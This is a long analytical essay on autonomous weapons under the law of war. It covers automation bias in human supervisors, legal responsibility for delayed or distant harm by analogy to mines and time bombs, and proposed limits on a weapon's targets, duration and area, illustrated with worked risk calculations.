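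How much people know about AI seems to affect how much they defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports a survey experiment in nine countries in which members of the public identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This is a concern for armies, which tend to give operators a short course on a system before they use it.

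The most encouraging result comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. The cadets judged AI advice more accurately and were less susceptible to automation bias, which the study attributes to training in decision-making and in AI. It calls this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the study tested individuals, and cadets answering an experimenter's questions are in a different situation from a tired crew at three in the morning. The study also warns that senior officers' organisational choices can lead to the same errors as automation bias, and it proposes experiments on teams. These would be worth running, because the crews in the F/A-18 case talked each other into the mistake.

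*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, compares the cockpit design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that the interface contributes to automation bias even among users as highly trained as airline pilots. Training alone therefore can't fix the problem. Hawley says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise nearly autonomous systems. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications but did not lengthen their training much, and he reported that the same kinds of mistake still turned up in tests when events did not go as expected.

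### Approving without judging

A person in the loop can also have too little time to stop a wrong attack. The best-known example is the reported use in Gaza of Lavender, an Israeli system that lists people it links to Palestinian armed groups. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it only recommends targets and people order the strikes.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarises what intelligence officers told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. The Lavender system reportedly produced tens of thousands of names. Officers spent around 20 seconds on each before a strike, often only to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew that the system misidentified some people. One officer described himself as a rubber stamp who added nothing.

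The Israeli military rejected this account when it appeared in April 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, denied using AI to identify militants, and said that its analysts had to examine every target independently to verify that it was lawful. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although an army can require independent examination while its personnel spend only 20 seconds on it. Only the records of individual strikes would show how often that happened.

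If the officers' figure of 20 seconds per name is right, one person can review 180 names an hour and 10,000 names in about 56 hours. At 20 minutes per name, 10,000 names would take more than 3,300 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The length of the review therefore limits how many people an army can attack. Twenty seconds is longer than the 12.5 seconds the sailor had for each missile, but the sailor only has to judge whether a fast object is a missile. An officer has to judge whether a named person is a fighter, whether he is where the system places him, and who else is in the building.

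The 20 seconds also have a different source. A missile's speed limits the sailor's time, but no incoming weapon forced an officer to finish a file in 20 seconds. In law, which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, including how much time there is. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who creates the time pressure by choosing a fast method cannot then use that pressure as an excuse. This seems right where the attacker loses little by waiting. It is harder to apply to a target who will be gone in ten minutes, because the attacker didn't create all of the urgency.

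### Do machines err less than hurried people?

Defenders of automatic weapons can accept nearly all of this and argue that, if people are so bad at supervising, a machine with nobody watching might make fewer mistakes.

People misidentify aircraft even when software plays little part, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In March 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six airmen survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes Central Command blaming Kuwaiti air defences. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at them. On 4 December 2026 the US lost an F-16 near Iran, and Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible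 for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026) reports that another American fighter is believed to have hit it. In 2003 a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot had apparently taken for an enemy one.

Adding a person to a good machine can also make things worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. The combination lost performance when the AI alone was better than the people, and gained when it was not. So a veto may do more harm as the machine improves, because the person increasingly overrules it when it is right.

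Hawley, though not an enthusiast, accepts a version of this for large salvos of ballistic missiles. He thinks that people who insist on supervising every shot in a saturation attack could be overwhelmed, and that trusting the system too little is dangerous, as is trusting it too much.

Lists of human errors do not show that machines err less, because nobody has counted how many correct decisions people made in similar conditions, or tested the software in the same ones. Comparing average error rates can also hide the value of a veto. A supervisor who reads radar tracks no better than the software may still catch an error it cannot detect by itself, because she knows something it doesn't, such as that a pair of Tornados is due back at about this time. Without such knowledge, she has the same data as the software and takes longer to read it, and the case for leaving her out is much stronger.

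Whether the veto is worth having then depends on how many false alarms there are. Take the 11 engagements of 2003, nine right and two wrong, and suppose that a supervisor with decent information would have stopped half of the wrong ones and mistakenly cancelled one in 20 of the right ones. On average she saves one aircraft and lets through a little under half a missile. That is a good result if the missile would have landed in the desert and a terrible one if it carried a chemical warhead towards a crowded camp. In a salvo at sea, with no friendly or civilian traffic for hundreds of kilometres, there are hardly any false alarms to catch, and the same supervisor would mostly cancel shots that the ship needed.

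## Why does the law hold people responsible for attacks that happen later and far away?

If a person watching a weapon often can't stop a wrong attack in time, legal responsibility has to rest mostly on something earlier, such as the decision to switch the weapon on. Suppose the crew of the air-base battery activates it at six in the evening and goes to the shelter, and at two in the morning it shoots down an airliner. Nobody chose the airliner as a target, and the crew may have been asleep. The usual legal argument that people are still responsible for those deaths has five steps.

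1. The law of war places duties on states, other parties to a conflict and individual people. A weapon is none of these.
2. The duties that concern attacks fall on the people who plan an attack, decide on it or carry it out.
3. No rule excuses those people because the harm came hours later or hundreds of kilometres away.
4. When the weapon selects a target, no new legal person has acted, so nobody has taken over from the people who decided to use it.
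5. Those people, and the state they serve, therefore still have to answer for the attack.

Treaties and military manuals fairly clearly support the claims about who has the duties. It is harder to show that no rule excuses distance or delay, because that means proving that something doesn't exist. Most of the dispute is about whether the machine's choice affects responsibility.

### Who has the duties

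The main text is article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its detailed duties to check the target and limit civilian harm apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people do their work before the attack, sometimes weeks before, and often in an office far from the target. The wording doesn't require them to be present when the weapon fires. The phrase doesn't cover someone who merely carries out an attack, but the same article requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, and its duty to cancel an unlawful attack can apply to a gunner as well as a general.

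The duties apply only to people who can do something about the attack. At a Sanremo roundtable, one speaker tied the duty to take precautions to "authority and practical capability" (International Institute of Humanitarian Law [IIHL], 2021). When they joined the treaty, some states declared that certain precautions bind only officers above a given level. Switzerland set that level at battalion commander but later withdrew its reservation. The speaker saw no reason to read such a limit into the text. Under the speaker's test, a private who is ordered to switch on the battery has few duties, and the officer who decided to leave it unattended overnight has most of them.

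The United States never ratified the protocol, so its position comes mainly from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. The Manual treats distinction and proportionality as duties of persons rather than of weapons. A passage revised in 2023 concerns "Persons who plan, authorize or make other decisions in conducting attacks". A commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series welcomed this wording because it identifies who has the obligations.

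American diplomats had already made this point to the expert group in a 2017 paper published by the Department of Defense: "Machines are not States or persons under the law." Their example was the homing missile, which armies have fired for decades. Nobody has ever required the missile to work out whether its target is lawful, because that is the job of whoever fires it. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the Pentagon's directive as a deliberate choice to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions" (the quotation marks are in the original). On this view, the software's output is a property of the weapon, like the spread of a shotgun, and the user has to allow for it.

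The ICRC, which wants a treaty banning many of these weapons, agrees with Washington here. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so only people can apply the law on their behalf. In the ICRC's account, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, though some advocates of autonomous weapons describe the machine as deciding.

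Governments and experts disagree about whether only people can perform the duties, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Some hold that people must make every judgement the law calls for. Others care mainly about avoiding unlawful harm and would, in principle, let a machine make some of the judgements. A middle group holds that people alone are responsible but may, and perhaps should, use machines where this reduces that harm.

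Boulanin and colleagues cite papers by the governments of Israel, Russia and the United States for the view that avoiding harm matters most. But the American paper, *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), also proposes the conclusion that the use of machines "does not provide a basis for excluding legal responsibility". For the United States at least, people can still be held responsible when a machine does some of the assessing. The CCW's member states had agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

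Under general international law, as the UN's International Law Commission set it out in 2001, a state is responsible for an act if the act is the state's own and breaches one of its obligations. Neither condition mentions how far away the harm occurred or how long it took. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, also without any limit of time or distance. The Protocol's drafters had reason to consider delayed harm, because by 1977 mines had been killing people long after the soldiers and sailors who laid them had gone, and governments had been making rules about them for seventy years. Without that history, the lack of a limit would be weak evidence that the rule covers such harm, since the drafters might have been thinking only of rifles.

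### Mines

Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted in the seas off China for years. A Chinese delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed five or six hundred of his countrymen. The conference adopted a convention on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It banned unanchored mines unless they became harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". States that laid anchored mines had to take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If they could no longer watch the mines, they had to warn shipowners and governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. When a war ended, each power had to do its utmost to remove the mines it had laid.

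More than a century ago, governments accepted that a state which loses control of a weapon keeps its existing duties and takes on extra ones. This principle applies well to a loitering munition or an unattended battery. The convention is less help with mistakes, because a contact mine explodes under any ship that hits it, whether a hospital ship or a battleship. It also has no provision on who must pay or stand trial.

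In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which ruled on the Corfu Channel case in 1949. The judges could not establish who had laid the mines, but they held Albania responsible because it watched the strait so closely that nobody could have laid a minefield there without its knowledge, and it had warned no one. An Albanian lookout had reported the destroyers nearly two hours before the first explosion, which left time for a warning. The judges based the duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity", since the 1907 convention applied only in war. Lawyers often cite the case as a precedent on responsibility for mines, but it decided a narrower point, that a state must warn ships about a minefield it knows is in its waters.

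The case is about a state that knew of a danger and gave no warning. By analogy, a government that knows an autonomous weapon is searching for targets in its waters and says nothing could be liable for what the weapon hits, whoever released it. The judgment is not a precedent for what the weapon's owner owes, because the court never identified the owner of the mines.

In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the same court did identify who had the mines laid. Early in 1984 mines had exploded in and around three Nicaraguan ports, injuring people, damaging ships and pushing up insurance rates. The court found that the US president had authorised a government agency to have them laid. The agency paid and instructed the men who laid them, and American agents supervised the work. The judges held the United States responsible for an unlawful use of force, among other breaches, and separately for failing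 to warn shipping. The United States had withdrawn from the proceedings by then, so nobody argued its side on the merits.

Nobody in Washington had chosen any of the ships, and the president had authorised the mining long before the explosions and far from them, but the court still held the United States responsible. It did not hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contras, the rebels it financed, because there was no proof that it had controlled the operations in which they committed them. Responsibility depended on who controlled the people involved. Of the court cases, this one best supports the stepwise argument, but it too has a limit. The court judged the laying of the mines and the failure to warn ships about them, both of which were wrong whichever ship came along. It did not need to decide what would follow if a state had used a weapon lawfully and the weapon had then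 selected the wrong ship.

The clearest written rule is in Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996. It makes each party to a conflict "responsible for all mines, booby-traps, and other devices employed by it" and requires the party to clear, remove, destroy or maintain them. The 1907 convention only implied this responsibility. The rule applies to the party, though, and doesn't settle which soldier is responsible. Most of the duties that follow from it concern clearing the devices.

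The protocol also shows how the law can handle weapons that fail unpredictably. Anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery must destroy themselves, and no more than one in ten may fail to do so within 30 days. With a back-up mechanism, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to ten may lawfully still be live after four months. The army is responsible for those mines even though nobody can predict which ones they will be.

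Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac ask which step in using an autonomous weapon is equivalent to laying a mine. The protocol's ban on indiscriminate use covers "any placement" of a mine that isn't aimed at a military objective, and they think the closest match is probably activation, with a possible exception for a weapon that starts searching only once it reaches a distant area. The ICRC draws the same parallel. But US policy treats mines separately, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, reproduced in Danzin's teaching case *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, does not apply to them. This exclusion affects which office reviews which weapon, not anyone's duties under the law of war.

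Mines were a failure in practice. The rules on responsibility were of limited use to people injured long after a war, such as a farmer who stepped on a mine ten years later. The ICRC calls the humanitarian consequences unacceptable and notes that states moved from restricting anti-personnel mines to banning them, which most did in 1997.

### Time bombs and long-range rockets

A person who lays a mine is responsible for it even though nobody picks the victim. Amended Protocol II also covers time bombs, because its "other devices" include munitions that go off automatically after a lapse of time. Whoever plants a time bomb is therefore responsible for it on the same terms as someone who lays a mine.

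Ordinary criminal courts have also held people responsible despite such a delay. In 2001 a Scottish court convicted the Libyan intelligence officer Abdelbaset al-Megrahi of the Lockerbie bombing. It found that a suitcase with a bomb and an electronic timer had left Malta on a morning flight in December 1988, changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and exploded over Scotland that evening. His lawyers disputed whether he had done it, and people still do, but the delay and distance gave him no defence. The murder conviction also covered the 11 Lockerbie residents among the 270 dead, whom the bomber can hardly have had in mind. Unlike the bomber, the crew of the battery did not mean to kill. That difference matters a great deal for crimes, but much less for whether anyone has to answer for what happened.

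The closest case involving a long-range attack comes from the war in Croatia. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the breakaway Croatian Serbs, had Orkan rockets fired at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away. The rockets were unguided, and each scattered 288 bomblets. Seven people died and more than 200 were injured. The defence argued that there were military targets in the city. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that their presence was irrelevant, because the weapon could not hit a specific target at that range. It convicted Martić and sentenced him to 35 years for this and other crimes.

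He had no idea where any given bomblet would land, and the judges treated the use of such a weapon on a city as the crime. Their reasoning applies directly to an autonomous weapon that can't reliably tell targets from other things, but poorly to one that nearly always can. Modern cruise missiles are an even less useful comparison, because a Tomahawk may fly for two hours but somebody chose its target before launch.

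No court has ruled on a weapon that sorts objects by itself and picks one. The closest earlier example is probably the American CAPTOR, a mine that entered service around 1979. It sat in deep water, detected submarines by their sound and released a homing torpedo. A navy that used it would have been responsible for the result under the general rules on mines and attacks, but no case tested this.

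### Does the machine's choice break the chain?

No new legal person acts when a weapon picks its target, but that doesn't settle whether the commander is responsible. Courts sometimes break the link between an act and a harm because another person freely chose to do the harm. If a man leaves his rifle unlocked and a burglar murders someone with it, the burglar is guilty of the murder, not the rifle's owner. But courts can also break the link when no other person is involved. If a driver breaks a cyclist's leg and lightning kills the cyclist on the way to hospital, the driver isn't guilty of killing him. A defence lawyer could therefore concede that the weapon is only a thing and still argue that its behaviour was as far outside the commander's control as the weather.

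This argument has some force for weapons that use machine learning. Such a weapon might attack a school bus for reasons its engineers can't reconstruct afterwards. The ICRC worries about weapons that start to function differently after an attack has begun, and about drone swarms whose combined behaviour people can predict only as a set of probabilities.

The reply is that the commander put the weapon there, whereas nobody causes lightning. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a market can't plead that tigers are unpredictable, because that is why letting it loose was wrong. The commander should likewise be judged for releasing the weapon.

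Often a weapon's behaviour is unpredictable only in the single case. Suppose tests show that a loitering munition picks a civilian vehicle on 2 per cent of its flights. Before any one flight, the commander can reasonably expect it to go right. Over 50 flights, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The commander can't know which flight will go wrong, but knows that one probably will, and accepts that by ordering all 50. Whether the commander's own decision was lawful depends on the military gain and on what else was available. American officials made a similar assumption in their 2020 paper, where they argued that a commander can respect distinction without intending to hit any specific target, if the aim is to hit a class of military objects and the weapon is reliable enough at finding them.

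The intervening-cause defence can also hurt the commander, because showing that nobody could have foreseen what the weapon would do strengthens the case that the commander should never have released it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports critics' view that some autonomous weapons are, by their technical nature, too unpredictable to use lawfully. The ICRC takes this view of any weapon whose output the user can't understand, predict or explain, and compares using one to "blind firing".

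This reply works for weapons known to be erratic and for weapons nobody has tested in the relevant conditions, since a commander can know either fact. It doesn't work for a well-tested weapon with a rare hidden fault. A sensor might pass thousands of trials and then misread one particular arrangement of wet scaffolding. Nobody would have been careless, and it would be unfair to call the commander's decision a reckless gamble. The United States told the expert group in 2017 that mere accidents and equipment malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if civilians die. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and lawyers think even the state isn't necessarily responsible for consequences nobody could reasonably foresee, which they call true accidents.

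Enemy interference is harder to classify. If a hacker redirects the munition at a hospital, a person has freely chosen the harm, which looks much more like the case of the burglar with the rifle. The hacker would then have carried out an attack and would also have duties under the law of war. But commanders can expect enemies to try this, and the ICRC lists hacking and spoofing among the ordinary dangers of using such weapons in war. A commander who sent out a weapon with a known security flaw would have a weak excuse.

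States have a version of the same defence, called force majeure. A state can escape responsibility if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. Boulanin and colleagues record the concern that complex weapons could make this plea easier. However, the International Law Commission's articles rule it out where the state "has assumed the risk of that situation occurring". A government would seem to have assumed that risk if it fielded a weapon after its own testers had warned that it behaves oddly in fog. This would be harder to argue if years of honest testing had missed the fault.

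### Having to answer without being guilty

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that the people who decided have to answer for their decision. The law judges that decision by the information they had or should have had at the time. Lawyers call this standard the Rendulic rule, after a German general.

In the autumn of 1944, just after Finland left the war, Lothar Rendulic commanded the army that retreated through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, as the Soviet army advanced. He believed the Soviets would pursue him along the coast, so his troops forced out the inhabitants and burned their houses to deny the Soviets shelter. The pursuit didn't come. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other generals in 1947 and 1948. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) records that he was charged with wanton destruction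 and pleaded that military necessity required it as the situation then appeared to him. The judges thought that, in retrospect, one could well conclude there had been no necessity. But they judged the situation as he had seen it, and found that he might have erred but was "guilty of no criminal act". They convicted him of other crimes, mainly over reprisal killings, and sentenced him to 20 years.

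The tribunal's wording leaned towards what he could honestly have concluded. Later law requires more than honesty. In 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, the general who besieged Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Under this test, an attacker who didn't look can be at fault.

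The American position is a little looser as written. In the passage that the Lieber Institute quotes, the 2023 Manual allows attacks despite some doubt about the target, provided that commanders decide in good faith on the information available at the time and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The other Lieber commentary on the revision notes that the word "reasonably" still doesn't qualify the available information. But the same update set out a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information indicates that they are military objectives, as the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced. Someone who sets a target profile has to apply that presumption in advance to objects nobody has yet seen, which is difficult when the profile is a list of radar signatures.

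In the airliner example, if the battery stood under a published air route and the crew left it in automatic mode all night, the officer in charge should have known that airliners would pass overhead, and the decision to activate it looks unlawful from the start. Suppose instead that there was no air route within 200 kilometres, that the officer had checked the notices to pilots, and that the airliner had turned off course with a sick passenger and a dead transponder. The officer still has to explain the decision to investigators, and the state may well pay the families. But given what the officer knew at six o'clock, there may have been no wrongful decision by anyone.

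The rule is awkward to apply when a decision is separated from the strike, because the earlier a person decides and the further away, the less they know about the moment of the strike and the less they might seem to have to answer for. The duty to verify is the main obstacle to commanders reducing their responsibility by activating a weapon early on little information, because it requires them to seek information where feasible. The ICRC adds that, before activation, users must assess every strike the weapon might make, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes before the strike. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon's use. If a commander can't make that assessment, not knowing what the weapon would meet is a reason not to activate it. Boulanin and colleagues likewise think that a state would presumptively be responsible for effects its agents could reasonably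 have foreseen, whether or not they foresaw them.

An army can also have information that doesn't reach the person who decides. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado didn't write the over-broad criteria that made a descending jet look like a missile. The Rendulic rule largely protects such a crew, so investigators turn to the people who did know, or whose job was to find out. The American list of those responsible for their own decisions therefore includes designers, developers and the officials who approve a weapon's purchase or deployment, as well as commanders and operators.

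The protection also weakens after the first accident, because there is usually a report, and the next commander who uses the same weapon in the same conditions has read it or should have.

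## How much time and area can one human decision cover?

A person who switches on a weapon and leaves is still responsible for what it does, but the longer it runs, the harder it is for her decision to be lawful. She relied on what she knew at activation, and conditions in a war zone change. A unit may withdraw, or a curfew may end and families may start using a road they had avoided. A larger area causes a similar problem, because she knows less about a whole province than about the valley in front of her. The law of war sets no maximum time or area for one decision.

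### One civilian lorry every twelve hours

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to circle over a stretch of road, with a target profile that matches the shape of an army lorry. Some civilian hauliers drive the same model. From weeks of surveillance she knows that one of theirs enters the area on average once in 12 hours. If these lorries come at a steady rate and independently of each other, the chance that at least one enters within t hours is

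1 − e^(−t/12)

where e is about 2.718. The term e^(−t/12) is the chance that none comes. To get it, cut the t hours into a great many short moments, each with the same small chance of a lorry, and multiply together the chances that each moment passes without one. The chance of at least one lorry is about 4 per cent for half an hour, 39 per cent for six hours and 86 per cent for a day. At 12 hours it is only 63 per cent, because two lorries sometimes come close together and leave a long gap.

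The munition has one warhead and dives on the first match, so a lorry that enters the area isn't necessarily hit, and the risk to civilian lorries depends heavily on how many army lorries use the road. If one army lorry passes every hour, 12 of every 13 matching lorries are military, and the chance of hitting a civilian one is at most about 8 per cent, however long the munition waits. But if the enemy unit has left, every lorry that still matches is civilian, and the chance over a day rises back towards 86 per cent. So the commander also needs to know whether the unit is still there.

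The steady rate is the weakest assumption. Suppose it holds only during a curfew that ends at six in the morning, after which one civilian lorry an hour comes through on average. A two-hour search that begins at five then has a 66 per cent chance of meeting one, compared with 15 per cent if the curfew had continued.

Area affects the risk in the same way as time. If traffic is similar everywhere, ten such stretches of road carry ten times as many lorries, so half an hour over all of them has the same risk as five hours over one, about 34 per cent.

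An army could make the commander renew her decision every half hour, but this lowers the risk only if she learns something each time, for instance by checking the roads that lead into the area. Otherwise, twelve half-hour searches at 4 per cent each carry the same total risk, 39 per cent, as a single six-hour search. If she finds out that the curfew is ending and stops the five o'clock search at six, the risk is 8 per cent instead of 66.

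### Is the attack the activation or each strike?

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The definition doesn't specify when an attack begins or ends. In their 2021 study for SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two ways to determine when an attack begins.

One way to decide when an attack begins is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. For the munition over the road, that could be when it selects the lorry, when it first identifies the lorry as a possible target, or as early as activation, because from then on everything in the search area is exposed. The other way is to look for the human act that triggers the attack. The study's comparison with minelaying suggests the attack begins at activation, or perhaps when the weapon arrives in a distant search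 area.

The United States told the expert group in 2019 that one firing might be only part of an attack and that activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. The point about activation is reasonable for a ship's gun that a crew switches on in an empty sea, since nobody is in danger and the gun may never fire. It is less convincing for a munition sent to search for targets over a road that people use.

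| If the attack is... | Proportionality compares... | The duty to cancel or suspend lasts... |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | The expected harm and gain of the whole mission | From activation until the weapon stops searching |
| The search, from arrival in the area | The same, with whatever people have learnt by then | From arrival until the weapon stops searching |
| Each strike | The harm and gain of that strike | For the moments between selection and impact |

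Suppose a commander releases 20 munitions and expects them to destroy 19 army lorries and one civilian lorry, killing the civilian driver. If activating the munitions counts as the attack, she can try to weigh that death against the military gain from destroying the army lorries, and the attack may well be proportionate. If each strike counts as an attack, the strike on the civilian lorry has no military gain to weigh against the death, and investigators would ask whether she did everything feasible to verify the target.

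The protocol limits this pooling by barring an attacker from treating clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether this rule stops an army from programming one weapon to strike several separate targets in a mission without further authorisation, or allows it when the targets belong to one larger military objective. They leave the answer to governments.

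Treating each strike as an attack also creates a timing problem, because the law expects the attacker to consider the circumstances at the time of the attack, but the commander made her decision hours earlier. The ICRC's requirement to assess every possible strike before activation removes this problem. This seems the soundest reading, because the commander can't weigh the haulier's death against gains made elsewhere, and she makes the judgement herself while she can still decide not to launch.

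An army could exploit the dispute over what counts as one attack by using both answers. When it weighs harm against military gain, it could treat the whole mission as one attack, so that the gains from all the strikes add up. If someone later asks why nobody called off the search, it could say that each strike was a separate attack and that there was nothing to cancel until the last few seconds.

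It is also unclear when an attack ends. Under the direct-danger approach, it could end when someone deactivates the weapon, when the weapon has used up its payload or when it stops searching. Boulanin and colleagues think a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, but one resumed after a suspension may not. So if a drone lands to recharge and takes off again with the same target profile, an army that wants to save time has a reason to call the landing a pause in the same attack.

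### Calling off an attack that nobody is watching

Article 57(2)(b) of the protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Read alone and literally, the rule would let an attacker avoid this duty by not watching the attack, because none of these facts would then become apparent.

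To avoid this result, some governments read the rule together with the duty of constant care and conclude that users must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to stop it. Boulanin and colleagues find this reading in a paper from the Non-Aligned Movement and in a joint commentary by states including Austria, Brazil and Germany. Even Thurnher, who favoured such weapons, has suggested that the duty to take precautions may restrict them more than the other two main duties.

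Other governments reply that the law requires only feasible precautions. If every attacker had to be able to call off every attack, they say, ordinary fire-and-forget missiles might be unlawful. They also doubt that a supervisor adds much when fighting happens at machine speed, and the Patriot cases support that doubt.

The missile comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person chose the missile's target and the missile reaches it quickly. At the rate of one civilian lorry in 12 hours, the chance that one enters during a one-minute flight is about 0.14 per cent. Missiles are a precedent for sometimes using a weapon that nobody can recall, but not for letting one search a road for six hours.

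Feasibility also depends on the attacker's earlier choices. Nobody can recall a munition that has no radio link, so the crew can hardly be at fault for failing to. But article 57 requires attackers to take feasible care in choosing weapons and methods, so investigators should ask whether the commander had a munition with a link available. If she did, and expected no jamming, her decision to use one without a link is hard to defend.

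Being able to deactivate a weapon is useful even when nobody is watching it, because someone elsewhere may learn that something is wrong. Suppose a liaison officer hears at two o'clock that evacuees will take the road at three, but the weapon's crew doesn't know. The army can stop the attack only if the officer knows whom to call and the crew can still deactivate the weapon.

### How far ahead and how far away

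In 2021 Boulanin and colleagues found that governments had not yet taken detailed positions on how far ahead of a strike a person may make the legal assessment, or when the user may assume that it still holds. The dominant view was that the assessment has to be closer to the use of force the more the situation changes and the more likely civilians are to be there. The chair's summary of the expert group's 2020 discussions called for human judgement to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to the attack.

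The lorry example makes this vague phrase more precise. Where civilian lorries arrive every 12 hours, half an hour counts as close but a day does not. If the profile matched something that civilians bring into the area only once in 1,000 hours, a search of nearly 42 hours would carry the same 4 per cent risk as a half-hour search for lorries. How many hours are too many therefore depends on what else in the area fits the profile.

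Boulanin and colleagues found general agreement that limiting the area where a weapon operates helps the user predict what it will do. Governments had not said how far the weapon may travel to its target area or how large that area may be. The study suggests considering the surroundings, the protected people and objects they might contain, and how well the weapon handles changes in its surroundings, such as the weather.

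A boundary can also be misused. Some states presume that any person or object inside a defined area of heavy fighting, which soldiers sometimes call a "kill box", is a legitimate target. The boundary then replaces information about who is there, and it goes out of date as soon as somebody walks across it. Boulanin and colleagues consider that relying on such indicators alone is arguably not enough to meet the legal duties. The weapon also needs a sound way of recognising its target inside the boundary.

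Networks of sensors and weapons make the area harder to define. The expert group's September 2026 characterisation covers a "combination" of weapons and technological components operating together. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that validates it and the launcher that fires may all change with the circumstances, so people may not be able to determine the combination in advance. If so, a commander who activates a launcher for one valley may be relying on a sensor two valleys away whose weaknesses she has never had to consider.

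### Proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it asked governments to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and to ensure that people can supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. In a December 2025 paper, it linked such limits to the duty to assess every possible strike beforehand.

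Limits on duration and area reduce the number of civilian lorries the weapon is likely to meet. A cap on the number of strikes limits how many times the weapon can repeat a mistake, though it doesn't make the first one much less likely. The choice of target type has the largest effect, because a profile that fits only battle tanks will match almost nothing that civilians drive.

A limit on targets can't account for soldiers who surrender. They may change from lawful targets to protected people in the second it takes to raise their hands, so no earlier assessment can reliably cover them. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC wrote that it struggles to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. It asked the expert group to prohibit weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

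Neither the ICRC's 2021 recommendations nor the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025 gives a number of hours or kilometres. A single number would fit badly, because a ship's gun left in automatic mode for days on the open sea can endanger civilians less than a munition over a town does in ten minutes. But governments have agreed on time limits for scattered mines, and they could set others for particular weapons in particular settings.

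The December draft of the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) says states should ensure human judgement and control through measures including limits on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements that the weapon undertakes autonomously. It also says states should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, restrict it to military objects, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement.

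Under the draft's clause on stopping the weapon, states should ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition that nobody can recall would therefore satisfy the clause if it had a timer. The timer would end the search after six hours, but it would not protect evacuees who reach the road in the third hour.

The measures on this list are all worded with "should". A separate paragraph prohibits using these weapons if the user can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. That provision is stronger in the lorry example, because a commander who has no idea how often civilians use the road can't anticipate the effects, whatever perimeter she draws.

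The July 2026 draft no longer restricted targets to military objects, which prompted the ICRC to ask for a limit to targets that are military by nature. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, also dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It kept the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report also specifies how people exercise that control and lists relevant measures.

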